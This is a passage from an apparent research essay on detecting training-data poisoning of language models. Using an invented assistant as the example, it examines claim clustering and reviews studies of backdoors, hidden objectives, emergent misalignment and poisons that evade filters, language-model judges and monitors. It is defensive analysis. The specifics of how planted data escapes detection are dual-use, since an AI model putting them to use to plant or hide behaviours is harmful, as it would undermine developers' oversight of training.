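If a loyalty needed 5,000 documents instead of 250, the sufficient distance in the 260-billion-token corpus would fall from about 2,500σ to 560σ. Among 260,000 documents about AI, it would fall from 79σ to 18σ. The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned documents, so multiplying that number by twenty reduces the distance by the same factor as searching a pool one-twentieth the size.

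However, a loyalty that has to work in many situations also needs varied documents. If the 5,000 documents covered 20 kinds of situation, and each kind moved the representations in its own direction, each group would again contain only 250 documents. The groups would still share the same principal. According to the essay, only so many governments, companies and individuals are plausible principals, so a defender could list them and examine the documents that mention each one. That might mean a few thousand documents for an obscure individual, but it would mean millions for a major government.

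## Could documents be grouped by the claims they share?

In the earlier calculation, narrowing the search from all documents about AI to those about one claim raised the poison fraction from about 0.1% to 5%, a level at which the 2018 methods did well on images. *Claim clustering* is a way to form that smaller pool. A language model extracts the claims each document makes, and a program then groups documents by those claims instead of by topic or style.

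The procedure has six steps:

1. Select the documents that describe how AI systems act.
2. Have a language model extract short statements from each document. Every statement should make sense on its own and record which system it concerns (the subject), what the system does (the behaviour), when it does so (the condition), and whether the document affirms or denies it (the stance).
3. Merge statements that mean the same thing.
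4. Embed the merged statements, not the documents.
5. Cluster the embeddings, so that closely related statements end up in one group.
6. Link each cluster back to the documents behind it, and to the websites or authors that published them.

Researchers developed these steps for other purposes, such as fact-checking and studying news, so most of the evidence about them comes from those fields.

### Seven documents about one assistant

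Suppose that an invented assistant called Bramble suggests a walk whenever a user is stuck. Seven documents mention the habit.

| Document | Passage about Bramble | Likely neighbours if whole documents are embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Baking blog | A baker's dough won't rise, and Bramble tells her to walk round the block before trying again | Bread recipes |
| Programming forum | A user stuck on a bug grumbles that Bramble has sent him out for a walk again | Other bug reports |
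| Science-fiction story | A pilot can't plot a course, and Bramble proposes a stroll on the garden deck | Space adventures |
| Product manual | If the user reports no progress, Bramble recommends a short walk | Other manuals |
| Local news report | Pupils stuck on fractions walk a lap of the playground on Bramble's advice | School news |
| Chess column | A reader can't solve a puzzle, and Bramble advises him to take the dog out | Chess columns |
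| Interview with a singer | She had half a chorus, and praises Bramble for suggesting a walk by the river | Music interviews |

Each passage takes up a sentence or two in a document of several hundred words. An embedding of the whole document mostly reflects its topic and genre, so the seven documents would lie far apart, each among clean documents with a similar topic and genre.

A language model could read each document and write down its claims about any AI system, stating any condition in general terms. For all seven documents, it should produce something close to "Bramble suggests a walk when a user is stuck". These statements don't mention dough, fractions or chess, so their embeddings lie close together. Linking the statements back to their documents then groups the seven, even though they have little else in common.

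Such a mix of genres is realistic. Tice and colleagues had language models write their synthetic documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. For each scenario, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the misaligned action.

### Which documents, and which statements?

The first choice is how widely to search. Tice and colleagues used a list of keywords as their filter. A similar list could miss the interview with the singer, who might mention Bramble without using the word "AI". A broader search would catch the interview but leave far more statements to sort.

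A developer could also delete the whole pool instead of clustering it. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model chose misaligned actions in 31% of scenarios instead of 45%. But deletion removes a lot of harmless text, and it worked less well than adding documents about well-behaved AIs.

The second choice is what to count as a statement. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that extracts claims for fact-checking. It goes through a text sentence by sentence, keeps the parts that someone could verify, works out what ambiguous words refer to, and splits the result into separate claims. In a test with GPT-4o on 396 long chatbot answers, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source text, and they captured about 88% of the verifiable details.

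Losing 12% of the details would do little harm to a group of 250 documents, since about 220 would remain. Lost context is a bigger problem. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric cars in which a guest supports government regulation. Without that context, the claim that he "supports government regulations" could be false, because he may hold different views on other industries. They checked whether missing context would change the result of a later fact-check, and about 80% of Claimify's claims passed. The equivalent error in the Bramble example is to drop the condition, because "Bramble suggests a walk" would also match an innocent document in which a user asks Bramble for weekend exercise.

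Claimify also discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it means. If someone mentions two assistants in a forum post and then complains that "it told me to go outside", Claimify drops the complaint because "it" could refer to either assistant. That is sensible in fact-checking, where a wrong claim is worse than a missing one, but someone searching for poisoned data may prefer to keep both readings.

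Tweets are a harder test than chatbot answers, which are tidier than most web text. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 batches of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election or the 2022 football World Cup and asked it for the main claims in each batch. One of the researchers had already listed the claims in 24 batches by hand. The model found 56% of these claims for the election and 63% for the World Cup, but only 29% and 23% were exact matches. The other matches were broader, narrower or differently framed. 87% to 88% of the links the model made between a claim and a tweet were correct.

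Most of the wrong links came from *extrapolation*, in which the model attributed to a tweet something that the tweet only hinted at. For example, it extracted the claim that FIFA is corrupt from a tweet blaming FIFA for enabling a situation. It also took some sarcasm literally and attributed some quotations to the person quoting them. At least one tweet in the batch did express each claim, so none was pure invention. Extrapolation could mislead a defender by pulling innocent documents into a suspicious group. The model might turn the singer's praise into "Bramble cares about its users' health", which would group it with thousands of documents about health apps.

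The two studies also define a claim in nearly opposite ways. Metropolitansky and Larson keep only statements that someone could verify, while Chausson and Ross keep those that express an opinion or take a side and leave out neutral ones. With the Bramble documents, the first rule would drop the singer's praise, and the second might drop the manual's plain description. A search for poison needs to cover both kinds of statement, as well as fiction, where neither rule fits well.

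Extracting claims also involves a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts for extracting statements from three sentences at a time. The simplest prompt missed about 0.06 relevant statements per passage. The one they chose missed 0.25 but scored slightly higher for accuracy, 4.69 against 4.58 out of 5. Accuracy mattered more to them because they wanted to measure how varied language models' claims are. A defender who can check a suspicious group by hand might prefer the more complete prompt.

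### When do two statements mean the same thing?

Embedding short statements removes most of the influence of topic and genre, but it doesn't reliably separate a claim from its opposite. Wright and colleagues compared the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with its negation, and the two embeddings had a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" gave a similarity of 0.81. Embeddings reflect the person and the kind of achievement a sentence describes, and adding "not" changes them little.

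They therefore merged statements by *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their program added a statement to a group only if the statement and at least one member of the group entailed each other, according to a small model trained for this task. They applied this method to 70 million statements from 1.7 million texts.

A language model then rated how well the members of each group belonged together. Groups formed by entailment scored 4.17 out of 5, and groups formed by similarity alone scored 3.48. However, entailment, the stricter method, left out more statements that belonged in a group. When the researchers checked leftover statements against a similar group, 13.8% belonged in it, compared with 0.4% for the similarity method. Wright and colleagues note that better settings might have improved the similarity method, so the size of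 the gap is uncertain.

For poison detection, statements wrongly left out of a group may matter more than those wrongly included. Taking the dog out entails taking a walk, but not the reverse. If the statement extracted from the chess column mentions the dog, a test that requires entailment in both directions leaves the column on its own. This is a reason to merge strictly first and then cluster more loosely. Merging joins "suggests a walk" with "recommends a stroll", and clustering can then add the statement about the dog.

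Comparing every statement with every other is impractical on a large corpus. Wright and colleagues obtained about 41 statements from each text they analysed. At that rate, 260,000 documents about AI would produce more than 10 million statements, and checking entailment in both directions for all of them would take around 200 trillion comparisons. Wright and colleagues instead compared each statement only with the ones most similar to it. With 20 candidates per statement, 10 million statements would need about 400 million comparisons. However, this method never compares two paraphrases if the encoder places them too far apart.

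These judgements are also difficult for larger language models. In *MultiClaimNet* (2025), three language models judged whether pairs of fact-checked claims, drawn from a collection in many languages, were similar. For pairs from different groups that might need merging, agreement between the models fell to between 41% and 69%, and all three gave the same answer for only 8,500 of 25,000 pairs. The researchers used only those 8,500 pairs, because a looser rule had merged claims that didn't belong together.

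Even a simple similarity cut-off needs human judgement. Chausson and Ross set six cut-offs, one for each community of Twitter users in the two datasets, by having people label 197 pairs of claims as equivalent or not. They then clustered 15,871 election claims into 9,332 groups. Most groups contained a single claim, so a person still had to merge duplicates, move misplaced claims and divide groups that were too broad.

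### How the Bramble group can fall apart

A change of wording can split the group. Suppose three of the seven documents have Bramble recommend "fresh air" instead of a walk. In context the meaning is the same, but the extracted statement might be "Bramble recommends fresh air when a user is stuck". The encoder could place it near statements about a smart thermostat that recommends opening a window. Those three documents would then be separated from the other four and grouped with innocent documents about ventilation. Asking the language model to state what the advice means, rather than repeat the words, would reduce this error but make the model more likely to extrapolate.

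The wrong granularity (how specific the statements are) can do more damage. If the model keeps every detail, it produces seven different statements about dough, bugs, orbits, fractions and so on, and each may end up in its own group. If it generalises too far, it writes "AI assistants encourage healthy habits", which keeps all seven documents together but also brings in every other document that supports this broad claim. If there are 5,000 of those, the share of Bramble documents in the group falls from 100% to 0.14%.

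No single level of generality suits every claim, and the defender doesn't know which claim someone has planted. There is also no natural place to stop dividing a statement into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a sentence about plastic-bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then divided further, down to the claim that California exists. A defender could keep several versions of each statement, from specific to general, and cluster at every level, but that would multiply the number of groups to inspect.

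Stance can cause documents to be merged into one group or split between groups. Suppose the makers of Bramble correct a rumour with a help page stating that Bramble does *not* suggest walks to users who are stuck. Judging by the Shannon example, an encoder would place this denial right beside the seven statements it contradicts. A person who opened the group would see what looks like an ordinary dispute about a product.

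The opposite error occurs if the model records approval as part of the stance. The programmer grumbles about the walks and the singer praises them, so a program that separates favourable from unfavourable statements would put their documents in different groups. Yet both documents could teach a model in training that Bramble suggests walks. For this purpose, stance should record whether a document affirms or denies the behaviour, not whether the writer likes it.

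An attacker could cause any of these errors deliberately, but they also arise from ordinary differences in writing, as in the example.

### Grouping stories across thousands of news sites

News researchers already group text by shared content on a very large scale. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles from 4,076 websites over 18 months. Because one article often covers several ideas, they split the articles into 428 million passages of at most 100 words and embedded each one. Clustering the passages produced 146,212 stories and took the equivalent of 12 days on one high-end graphics processor, so computation would not be an obstacle to clustering 10 million short statements about AI.

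In a check of 30 clusters, about 99% of the passages fitted their cluster's story. That figure doesn't count passages the program should have included but missed. A separate test on pairs of news articles counted both false matches and missed ones, and the method's F1 score for recognising when two articles covered the same story was 0.79.

A story is broader than a claim, however. Hanley and colleagues define it as a set of documents about the same event or issue, whatever position they take. Of the stories, 62.5% appeared on sites rated reliable as well as sites rated unreliable, but the two kinds of site often differed in attitude. For example, 32% of articles on the unreliable sites were against Ukraine, compared with 13% on the reliable ones. A defender who grouped documents only by story would put opposite claims together.

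Hanley and colleagues therefore measured stance separately, with a model that labels a passage as for, against or neutral towards a named thing. Its F1 score was 0.78 on a standard test with subjects absent from its training data, and 0.85 on news text. A separate stance step is workable but makes a fair number of mistakes. It also measures something slightly different from agreement with a claim, since a passage can be for Bramble without affirming that Bramble suggests walks.

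The study is most useful as a model for the last step, linking clusters to sources. Hanley and colleagues used the order in which websites published each story to estimate which sites tend to repeat which others. This revealed a network of sites that present themselves as local news but belong to one company, Metric Media. A defender might similarly discover that a baking blog, a chess column and a music magazine that make the same claim about Bramble have one owner. The defender could then investigate that owner's sites, though shared ownership doesn't prove that anyone planted the claim.

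They discarded every cluster in which half or more of the passages came from a single website, because many of these were page headers or authors' biographies. This rule would be risky in a search for poison. If an attacker published most of the planted documents on one site, it would discard them too.

### Clustering what a language model writes about a text

Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with Claude, is a precedent for working from a model's description of text instead of the raw text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio embeds the summaries, clusters them with k-means, and has a model write a title for each cluster. It then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to specific.

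The question given to the summarising model determines what the members of each cluster have in common. Tamkin and colleagues point out that asking about a conversation's topic groups conversations differently from asking about the user's prompting style. Claim clustering uses the same effect by asking what each document claims an AI system does.

Each stage of Clio worked well when people checked it. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. The most common error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects. Such omissions would matter for documents that mention Bramble only in passing. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that about 3% in each cluster didn't clearly belong there.

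To test the whole system, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters, then assigned the clusters to categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a second set, about harmful subjects. The drop may be partly due to poorer data, because Claude was evasive when it wrote about such subjects. Both sets used broad categories, such as financial planning. Two opposite claims about the same assistant would fall into the same broad category, so the 94% accuracy does little to show whether Clio could separate them.

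Clio has also found coordinated abuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio grouped the conversations even though some of the abusers varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning can reveal a campaign made up of conversations that look harmless individually. However, the cluster was large, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare patterns.

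Cost probably wouldn't stop a developer from trying this on training data. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $49 to process 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each with Clio, at 2024 prices. At that rate, 260,000 documents would cost about $130, and the 24 million that a broad AI filter might select would cost about $12,000. Extracting separate statements would cost more, because the model has to write more text.

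Later systems show that a cluster can have a good title without being well defined. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of 64 text clusters for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written titles and membership rules. A language model used these descriptions to assign held-out texts to clusters, and was right 56% of the time. Guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so the descriptions were informative, but they didn't separate neighbouring clusters well. This task is harder than the one given to Clio's reviewers, who only had to decide whether a conversation suited the title it already had.

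Several of these systems write a title after reading a small part of the cluster. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), a model summarises the five texts nearest the cluster's centre and judges from them whether the cluster is coherent. *HERCULES* (2025), which builds a hierarchy much as Clio does, shortens the sample texts before a model reads them. Both shortcuts save money when the aim is to describe a collection. But if planted documents make up 5% of a cluster, a random sample of five texts would miss them all about 77% of the time, and the five texts nearest the centre would never include planted documents at the edge. A defender therefore needs to count and compare all the members of a cluster rather than rely on its title.

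### The nearest complete system

Chausson and Ross come closest to the full procedure, since they extract claims, embed them, cluster them and trace them back to groups of users. They obtained 594 distinct claims from the election tweets, and the results clearly separate the communities. The most common claim among Trump's supporters was that someone had stolen or rigged the election, while among Biden's it was that Biden had won. Grouping by topic would have put these two claims together under the election result.

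However, the system is designed to find common claims, and two of its shortcuts would hide rare ones. Chausson and Ross started with 71 million election tweets, drew 600,000 at random, and had Claude read 54,000 of those. They then set aside every group of claims supported by fewer than five tweets, which removed 89% of the groups. If 250 of the 71 million tweets had carried a planted claim, only about two would have been among the 600,000 drawn. A defender would have to extract claims from every document and keep the small groups, and would then have thousands of them to examine.

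They also found more claims when they sorted the tweets by topic and community before extraction, so that each batch contained related tweets. When they mixed the batches at random, the share of claims found fell from 56% to 48% for the election and from 63% to 51% for the World Cup. A claim may be easier to detect when it recurs within a batch. If so, sorting by topic would not provide this advantage for planted documents spread over many topics. The seven Bramble documents, for example, would go into seven different batches, and the claim would appear only once in each.

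### Has anyone tested it against poison?

No published work appears to have tested claim clustering on planted documents. The evidence so far covers separate parts of the procedure and comes from text that was not written to hide a shared purpose from a training filter.

The closest experiment to claim clustering is one of the defences that Draganov and colleagues tried against Phantom Transfer, their poison that shifts a model's sentiment. A language model, GPT-5.1-mini, looked through 1,000 training examples for suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched one. Like claim clustering, this involves looking across many examples before judging each one, but it uses no clusters. Draganov and colleagues report that filtering by a language model stops standard poisons but didn't stop Phantom Transfer.

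That failure is only weak evidence against claim clustering. The poisoned examples were short answers to everyday questions, such as a temperature conversion, and two filters had already removed any reference to the target, so they contained no relevant claim to extract. The datasets in the main experiments also consisted entirely of poison, so a method that looks for an unusual minority would have had no majority to compare it with.

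Finding themes in a sample can miss poison when it is rare. A random sample of 1,000 from the 260,000 documents about AI would contain, on average, one of the 250 planted documents, which is too few to form a theme. If the same-sized sample came from the whole corpus of 260 million, the chance of it containing even one would be about 0.1%.

Having a language model judge one document at a time is simpler and has at least been tested. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 training conversations at each of three poison fractions. Among the conversations given the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisons when the poison fraction was 12.5%, 3 of 5 when it was 6.25%, and 1 of 3 when it was about 3%. These counts are too small to show how fast precision falls. They also leave out poisons that received lower ratings. The sample at 12.5% should have contained about 12 poisons, but only 5 received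 the highest rating.

Judging documents one at a time and clustering them by claim should miss different poisons. A judge can recognise Lamerton and Roger's extreme examples individually, but would have no reason to object to any of the seven Bramble documents when reading them separately. Claim clustering would at least show that seven unrelated publications describe the same odd habit. It would miss a single harmful document whose claim appears nowhere else, though the judge might catch it. Both methods require a language model to read every document, so a developer could ask it to rate each document and list its claims in the same pass.

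In an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, partly using documents about how AI models behave, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger, the work showed that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more readable features, can recover a hidden objective. Direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. Both techniques examine the trained model, so these results don't show whether grouping the training documents by claim would have exposed the objective.

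Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and had an automated investigator audit them. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. If the same is true of planted web pages, a developer who misses a group of documents before training has a somewhat better chance of noticing its effect afterwards.

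## What if no single document states the claim?

Claim clustering starts from sentences such as "Bramble suggests a walk when a user is stuck". If no planted document contains a sentence like that, the method may have nothing to group. A *latent claim* is a proposition that several documents support, even if they word it differently or never state it. The table gives an example of each way the claim can be missing from the text.

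| Where the claim lies | Example | What claim clustering can find |
|---|---|---|
| Each document implies it | A man stuck on a crossword reads Bramble's reply and goes to fetch his shoes | The claim, if the language model writes down implications as well as statements |
| It follows only from many documents together | 200 documents each mention one dish that Bramble recommended, and no dish contains meat | The documents, if they share a subject, but not the conclusion |
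| No readable claim carries the effect | Ordinary answers to ordinary questions shift the trained model's preferences | Nothing |

The poisons in the last two rows are *aggregate-only*: their effect comes from the whole set, and each document looks harmless alone.

### When each document implies the claim

A reader of the crossword story can infer that Bramble suggested a walk, although the text doesn't quote the reply. A language model could make the same inference if instructed to write down what a passage implies. But it may then extrapolate too far, a problem Chausson and Ross found in claims drawn from tweets. The man might instead have fetched his shoes because Bramble reminded him of an appointment.

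Having many documents makes a planted claim easier to distinguish from the language model's errors. Claims wrongly inferred from innocent documents should vary widely, while a planted claim would recur. A defender could mark implied claims as uncertain and act on one only when many documents support it. This fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, such as inferring a concern for health from every mention of exercise.

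### When the claim follows only from many documents

Suppose half the dishes people usually recommend contain meat. One meatless dish is then twice as likely if Bramble avoids meat as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence. Each further meatless dish doubles this ratio, and after 20 dishes it passes a million to one.

A language model would extract statements such as "Bramble recommended lentil soup" and "Bramble recommended mushroom risotto" from these documents. Clustering could group the statements because they share a subject and a behaviour, but none of them mentions meat. To reach the conclusion, the defender has to notice that meat is missing, out of the countless things the group might lack.

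This matters because models can learn more than their training documents state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that models can infer a fact from evidence scattered across training documents and use it later without any of those documents in the prompt. They call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning* and tested it with five tasks.

| Task | What each training example shows | What the model has to infer |
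|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance between a hidden place and a known city | Which place it is |
| Coins | The result of a coin flip | How biased the coin is |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's definition |
| Mixture of functions | One input and output of an unnamed function | Which functions are in use |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden bits is odd or even | The value of each bit |

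In the first task, the hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each under a meaningless name such as City 50337. Each example gave the distance from a hidden place to a known city at least 2,000 km away, with noise added by the researchers. One distance puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second circle crosses the first at two points, and a third picks out one of them. A handful of examples together can therefore nearly identify the place, although no single example does.

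Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per place. The models could estimate distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They also answered questions unlike anything in the training data, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. A model might answer "France" regardless of the place, so the researchers checked how often it gave the same answers when asked about the other hidden places. The models consistently did better than this baseline.

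GPT-3.5 beat the baselines in the other four tasks too, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. The researchers didn't compare them on Functions because fine-tuning GPT-4 was expensive. The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they can probably infer more, but the researchers left open how far the ability extends to more complex facts.

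A defender might put a batch of documents into a language model's prompt and ask what they imply together. When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples, it did worse than after fine-tuning on all five tasks, and essentially failed on three of them. This is weak evidence against the defence, because they didn't let the model reason step by step. A current model that can do calculations could very probably identify an unnamed city as Paris from 200 of its distances to other cities. Choosing which 200 documents to show the model is harder.

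Claim clustering could help with that choice. In four of the tasks, the examples name the subject the model has to learn about, so extracted statements about City 50337, for instance, would form one large group. The examples in the mixture task don't name a subject, but the models still learned from them. Such documents share only a format, so claim clustering would have no subject to group them by.

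These experiments also made learning easy, because the models trained only on examples of the task, with thousands for each hidden place. The experiments don't show how many scattered hints a model would need if the hints made up a tiny part of a web corpus.

### When facts add up to a character

Documents about AI behaviour can also combine with other kinds of training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. One was Pangolin, a German-speaking chatbot invented by Berglund and colleagues. The training data described the chatbots' habits but contained no examples of those habits. When the researchers filled the model's conversation history with replies in German and asked for its name, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. It did poorly at naming the other two chatbots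 but better at describing their habits.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models on increasingly strong examples of another chatbot's habit of using words that begin with a vowel. A model that had already trained on a description of the habit picked it up more strongly than one that hadn't. Planted descriptions might therefore make later examples more effective, even if neither has much effect alone. Claim clustering could find the descriptions, because they state the habit, but it wouldn't show how they interact with the examples.

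A model can also draw a conclusion much broader than the facts it was trained on. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that each looked innocuous but together pointed to Hitler. The model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A group of statements about one person's tastes and habits would look like trivia to anyone who didn't ask whom they described.

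*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a defence that does assess the whole set. A language model first rates a fine-tuning dataset on several questions, including whether it teaches a coherent misaligned character. Using that forecast, it then judges each example by whether training on many like it would contribute to misalignment. For poison that is visible only in aggregate, this is a better test than whether the example is harmful in itself. But it relies on the first step, because a judge that misses the character in the whole set won't recognise its traits in individual examples.

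### When there is no claim to read

Phantom Transfer is the clearest case of poison without a claim. Its short answers carry a preference for a person, country or religion they never mention. Draganov and colleagues measured the effect by asking the trained model about 50 questions, such as which country it likes best. Over 32 training runs without a defence, the models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on similar clean data. Data from Google's Gemma-3 also shifted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whereas the preference in the owl experiment passed only between models with the same base.

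The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after various defences had filtered or rewritten the data. The baseline removes a random tenth of the examples.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
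| Language-model judge, not told about the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Activation clustering lowered the average from 60% to 50%, while spectral signatures and SPECTRE made almost no difference. Each figure comes from one trained model and about 50 questions, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance. But activation clustering scored lower than the baseline for all four targets, which suggests a small real effect. Paraphrasing helped most, but the success rate after paraphrasing was still 36% across all the models that Draganov and colleagues tested.

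The judges detected little of the poison. The judge given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the examples for any target, but 7.8% of the comparable clean data, so its flags were useless here. The other judge was given the target and a description of how the attack worked, and still flagged at most 5.8%.

Draganov and colleagues checked that the same kind of judge could catch other poisons. Without a description of the attack, it found every example of a backdoor with an odd trigger word, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. With a description, it found every poison in two datasets from Betley and colleagues, including the biographical facts, with almost no false alarms. In another test, a judge based on GPT-5 looked for answers that encoded hidden information. Given the code, it removed all 1,035 encoded examples in each of two datasets and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

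These controls show that the judges were competent when each example contained something they could recognise. But only the informed judge saw the biographical facts, so the controls don't show that a judge would have worked out the pattern on its own.

### Was this a fair test of clustering?

The main datasets were entirely poison, so ε was 1 and the variance that separates poisons from clean examples, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², was zero. Whatever a clustering method removed, only poison would remain. The success rate could fall only because fewer examples remained or because the method happened to remove the most potent ones. The results therefore can't show whether clustering would find the same poison if it made up a minority of a dataset.

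The choice of representation also made the poisons harder for the defences to detect. Draganov and colleagues used embeddings from MPNet, a separate encoder that hadn't been trained on the poisons, so training hadn't amplified any differences between the poisons and clean data.

The questions and answers also had no class labels to divide them by. The paper's appendix gives settings for the word-frequency filter, the judges, the paraphrasing and a trained classifier, but not for activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE. A reader can't tell how the researchers formed the groups or how many examples each method removed, which makes the small differences between the methods hard to interpret.

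A fairer test would hide Phantom Transfer examples in a larger clean dataset, train a model on the mixture, and cluster that model's own activations at several poison fractions. Draganov and colleagues built a mixed dataset of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples for a version of the attack with a trigger. An informed judge and paraphrasing both failed on it, but they don't report a clustering test. Clustering that mixture would have been hard too, since both 2018 methods did badly in Tamang's tests when half of a class was poison.

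Clustering would work better at lower poison fractions, but this attack's success depends on the percentage of poison, so detection may be easiest when the attack is less dangerous. It is unknown how low the fraction must be for clustering to work, or how effective the attack would still be at that level. Draganov and colleagues warn that diluting the poison takes a large supply of data that the defender can trust.

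Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier with 4 billion parameters on labelled examples of clean data and of all four poisons. It sorted new examples into the five classes with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the others at between 34% and 56%. These results suggest that a single example carries only a faint trace of the poison. Averaging over thousands of examples could make the trace obvious, but only to a defender who knows what to average and has similar clean data for comparison.

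### Harm that depends on form or on other data

Screening can fail even when the poison is visible in the text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. They deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor over many attempts, which an attacker outside the company normally couldn't do. The result still weakens the case for relying on a single screen, and a claim extractor that ignores fiction would have the same weakness.

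Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A defender who tests a suspicious group by training a model on that group alone could therefore wrongly clear it, and would find nothing to flag in the clean examples either.

The form of a text can matter as much as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary human-written text could cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. They concluded that relevant content is not enough, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also plays an important role. Claim clustering deliberately discards structure and phrasing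 so that it can group documents from different genres. If the harm lies partly in the form, this first step discards some of the evidence.

### Measuring what the data would teach

If the text doesn't reveal the effect, a defender can look for it inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues represent a trait, such as flattery, as a direction in a model's activations. They find it by subtracting the average activations for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. A defender can then measure how far each example lies along that direction before training on it. The example doesn't have to mention the trait, but the defender has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

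Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for effects without naming them first. They study *preference data*, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, and then proceed in four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, such as those for religious texts.
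2. Group the pairs of responses by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which one was preferred.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same measure for all the other pairs.

The second step forms the groups without using the preferences, so that the grouping doesn't determine the result. The fourth step removes effects found across the whole dataset, such as a general preference for longer responses. The remaining effects predict what the model will learn to do more or less often on that subject. Bhalla and colleagues keep a prediction only if the direction of change is the same in both halves of the data.

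They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset. The predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual changes. The figure was 58% when they predicted how responses would change for particular kinds of prompt. Such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

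The method also found problems that nobody is known to have planted. Some of the preferred responses in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and after training, the model was worse at resisting such requests in tests. Other examples rewarded flattering answers to speculative questions about physics. A judge might have spotted the unsafe responses one at a time, but a pattern limited to one subject is easier to see by comparing groups.

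This method clusters data by what it rewards. The choice between two responses works as a label, much as "positive" and "negative" did for the film reviews. Web pages don't come in such pairs, so they lack this label. Bhalla and colleagues did adapt the method to unpaired examples from an earlier stage of training, where they found a large group of questionable fan fiction, but their main results depend on the pairs.

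The researchers also planted traits by altering 5% of the training data. One trait made the model mention goblins in half of its responses on a standard set of tasks. Several changes to the training process greatly reduced such traits. However, the researchers already knew which trait to suppress and had built a direction for it from separate examples. The experiment shows that a defender can counter a known trait, but not whether the method would have discovered an unknown one.

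Draganov and colleagues consider this kind of analysis a promising response to Phantom Transfer, but one of their experiments gives reason for caution. They extracted a direction for liking a target, much as one would extract a persona vector, and used it to steer a model as it generated training data. The answers openly praised the target, yet models trained on them usually named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. The subtle data from the original attack worked much better. A direction that captures how a model expresses a preference may therefore miss the features of the data that instill that preference in another model.

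### Comparing the model before and after training

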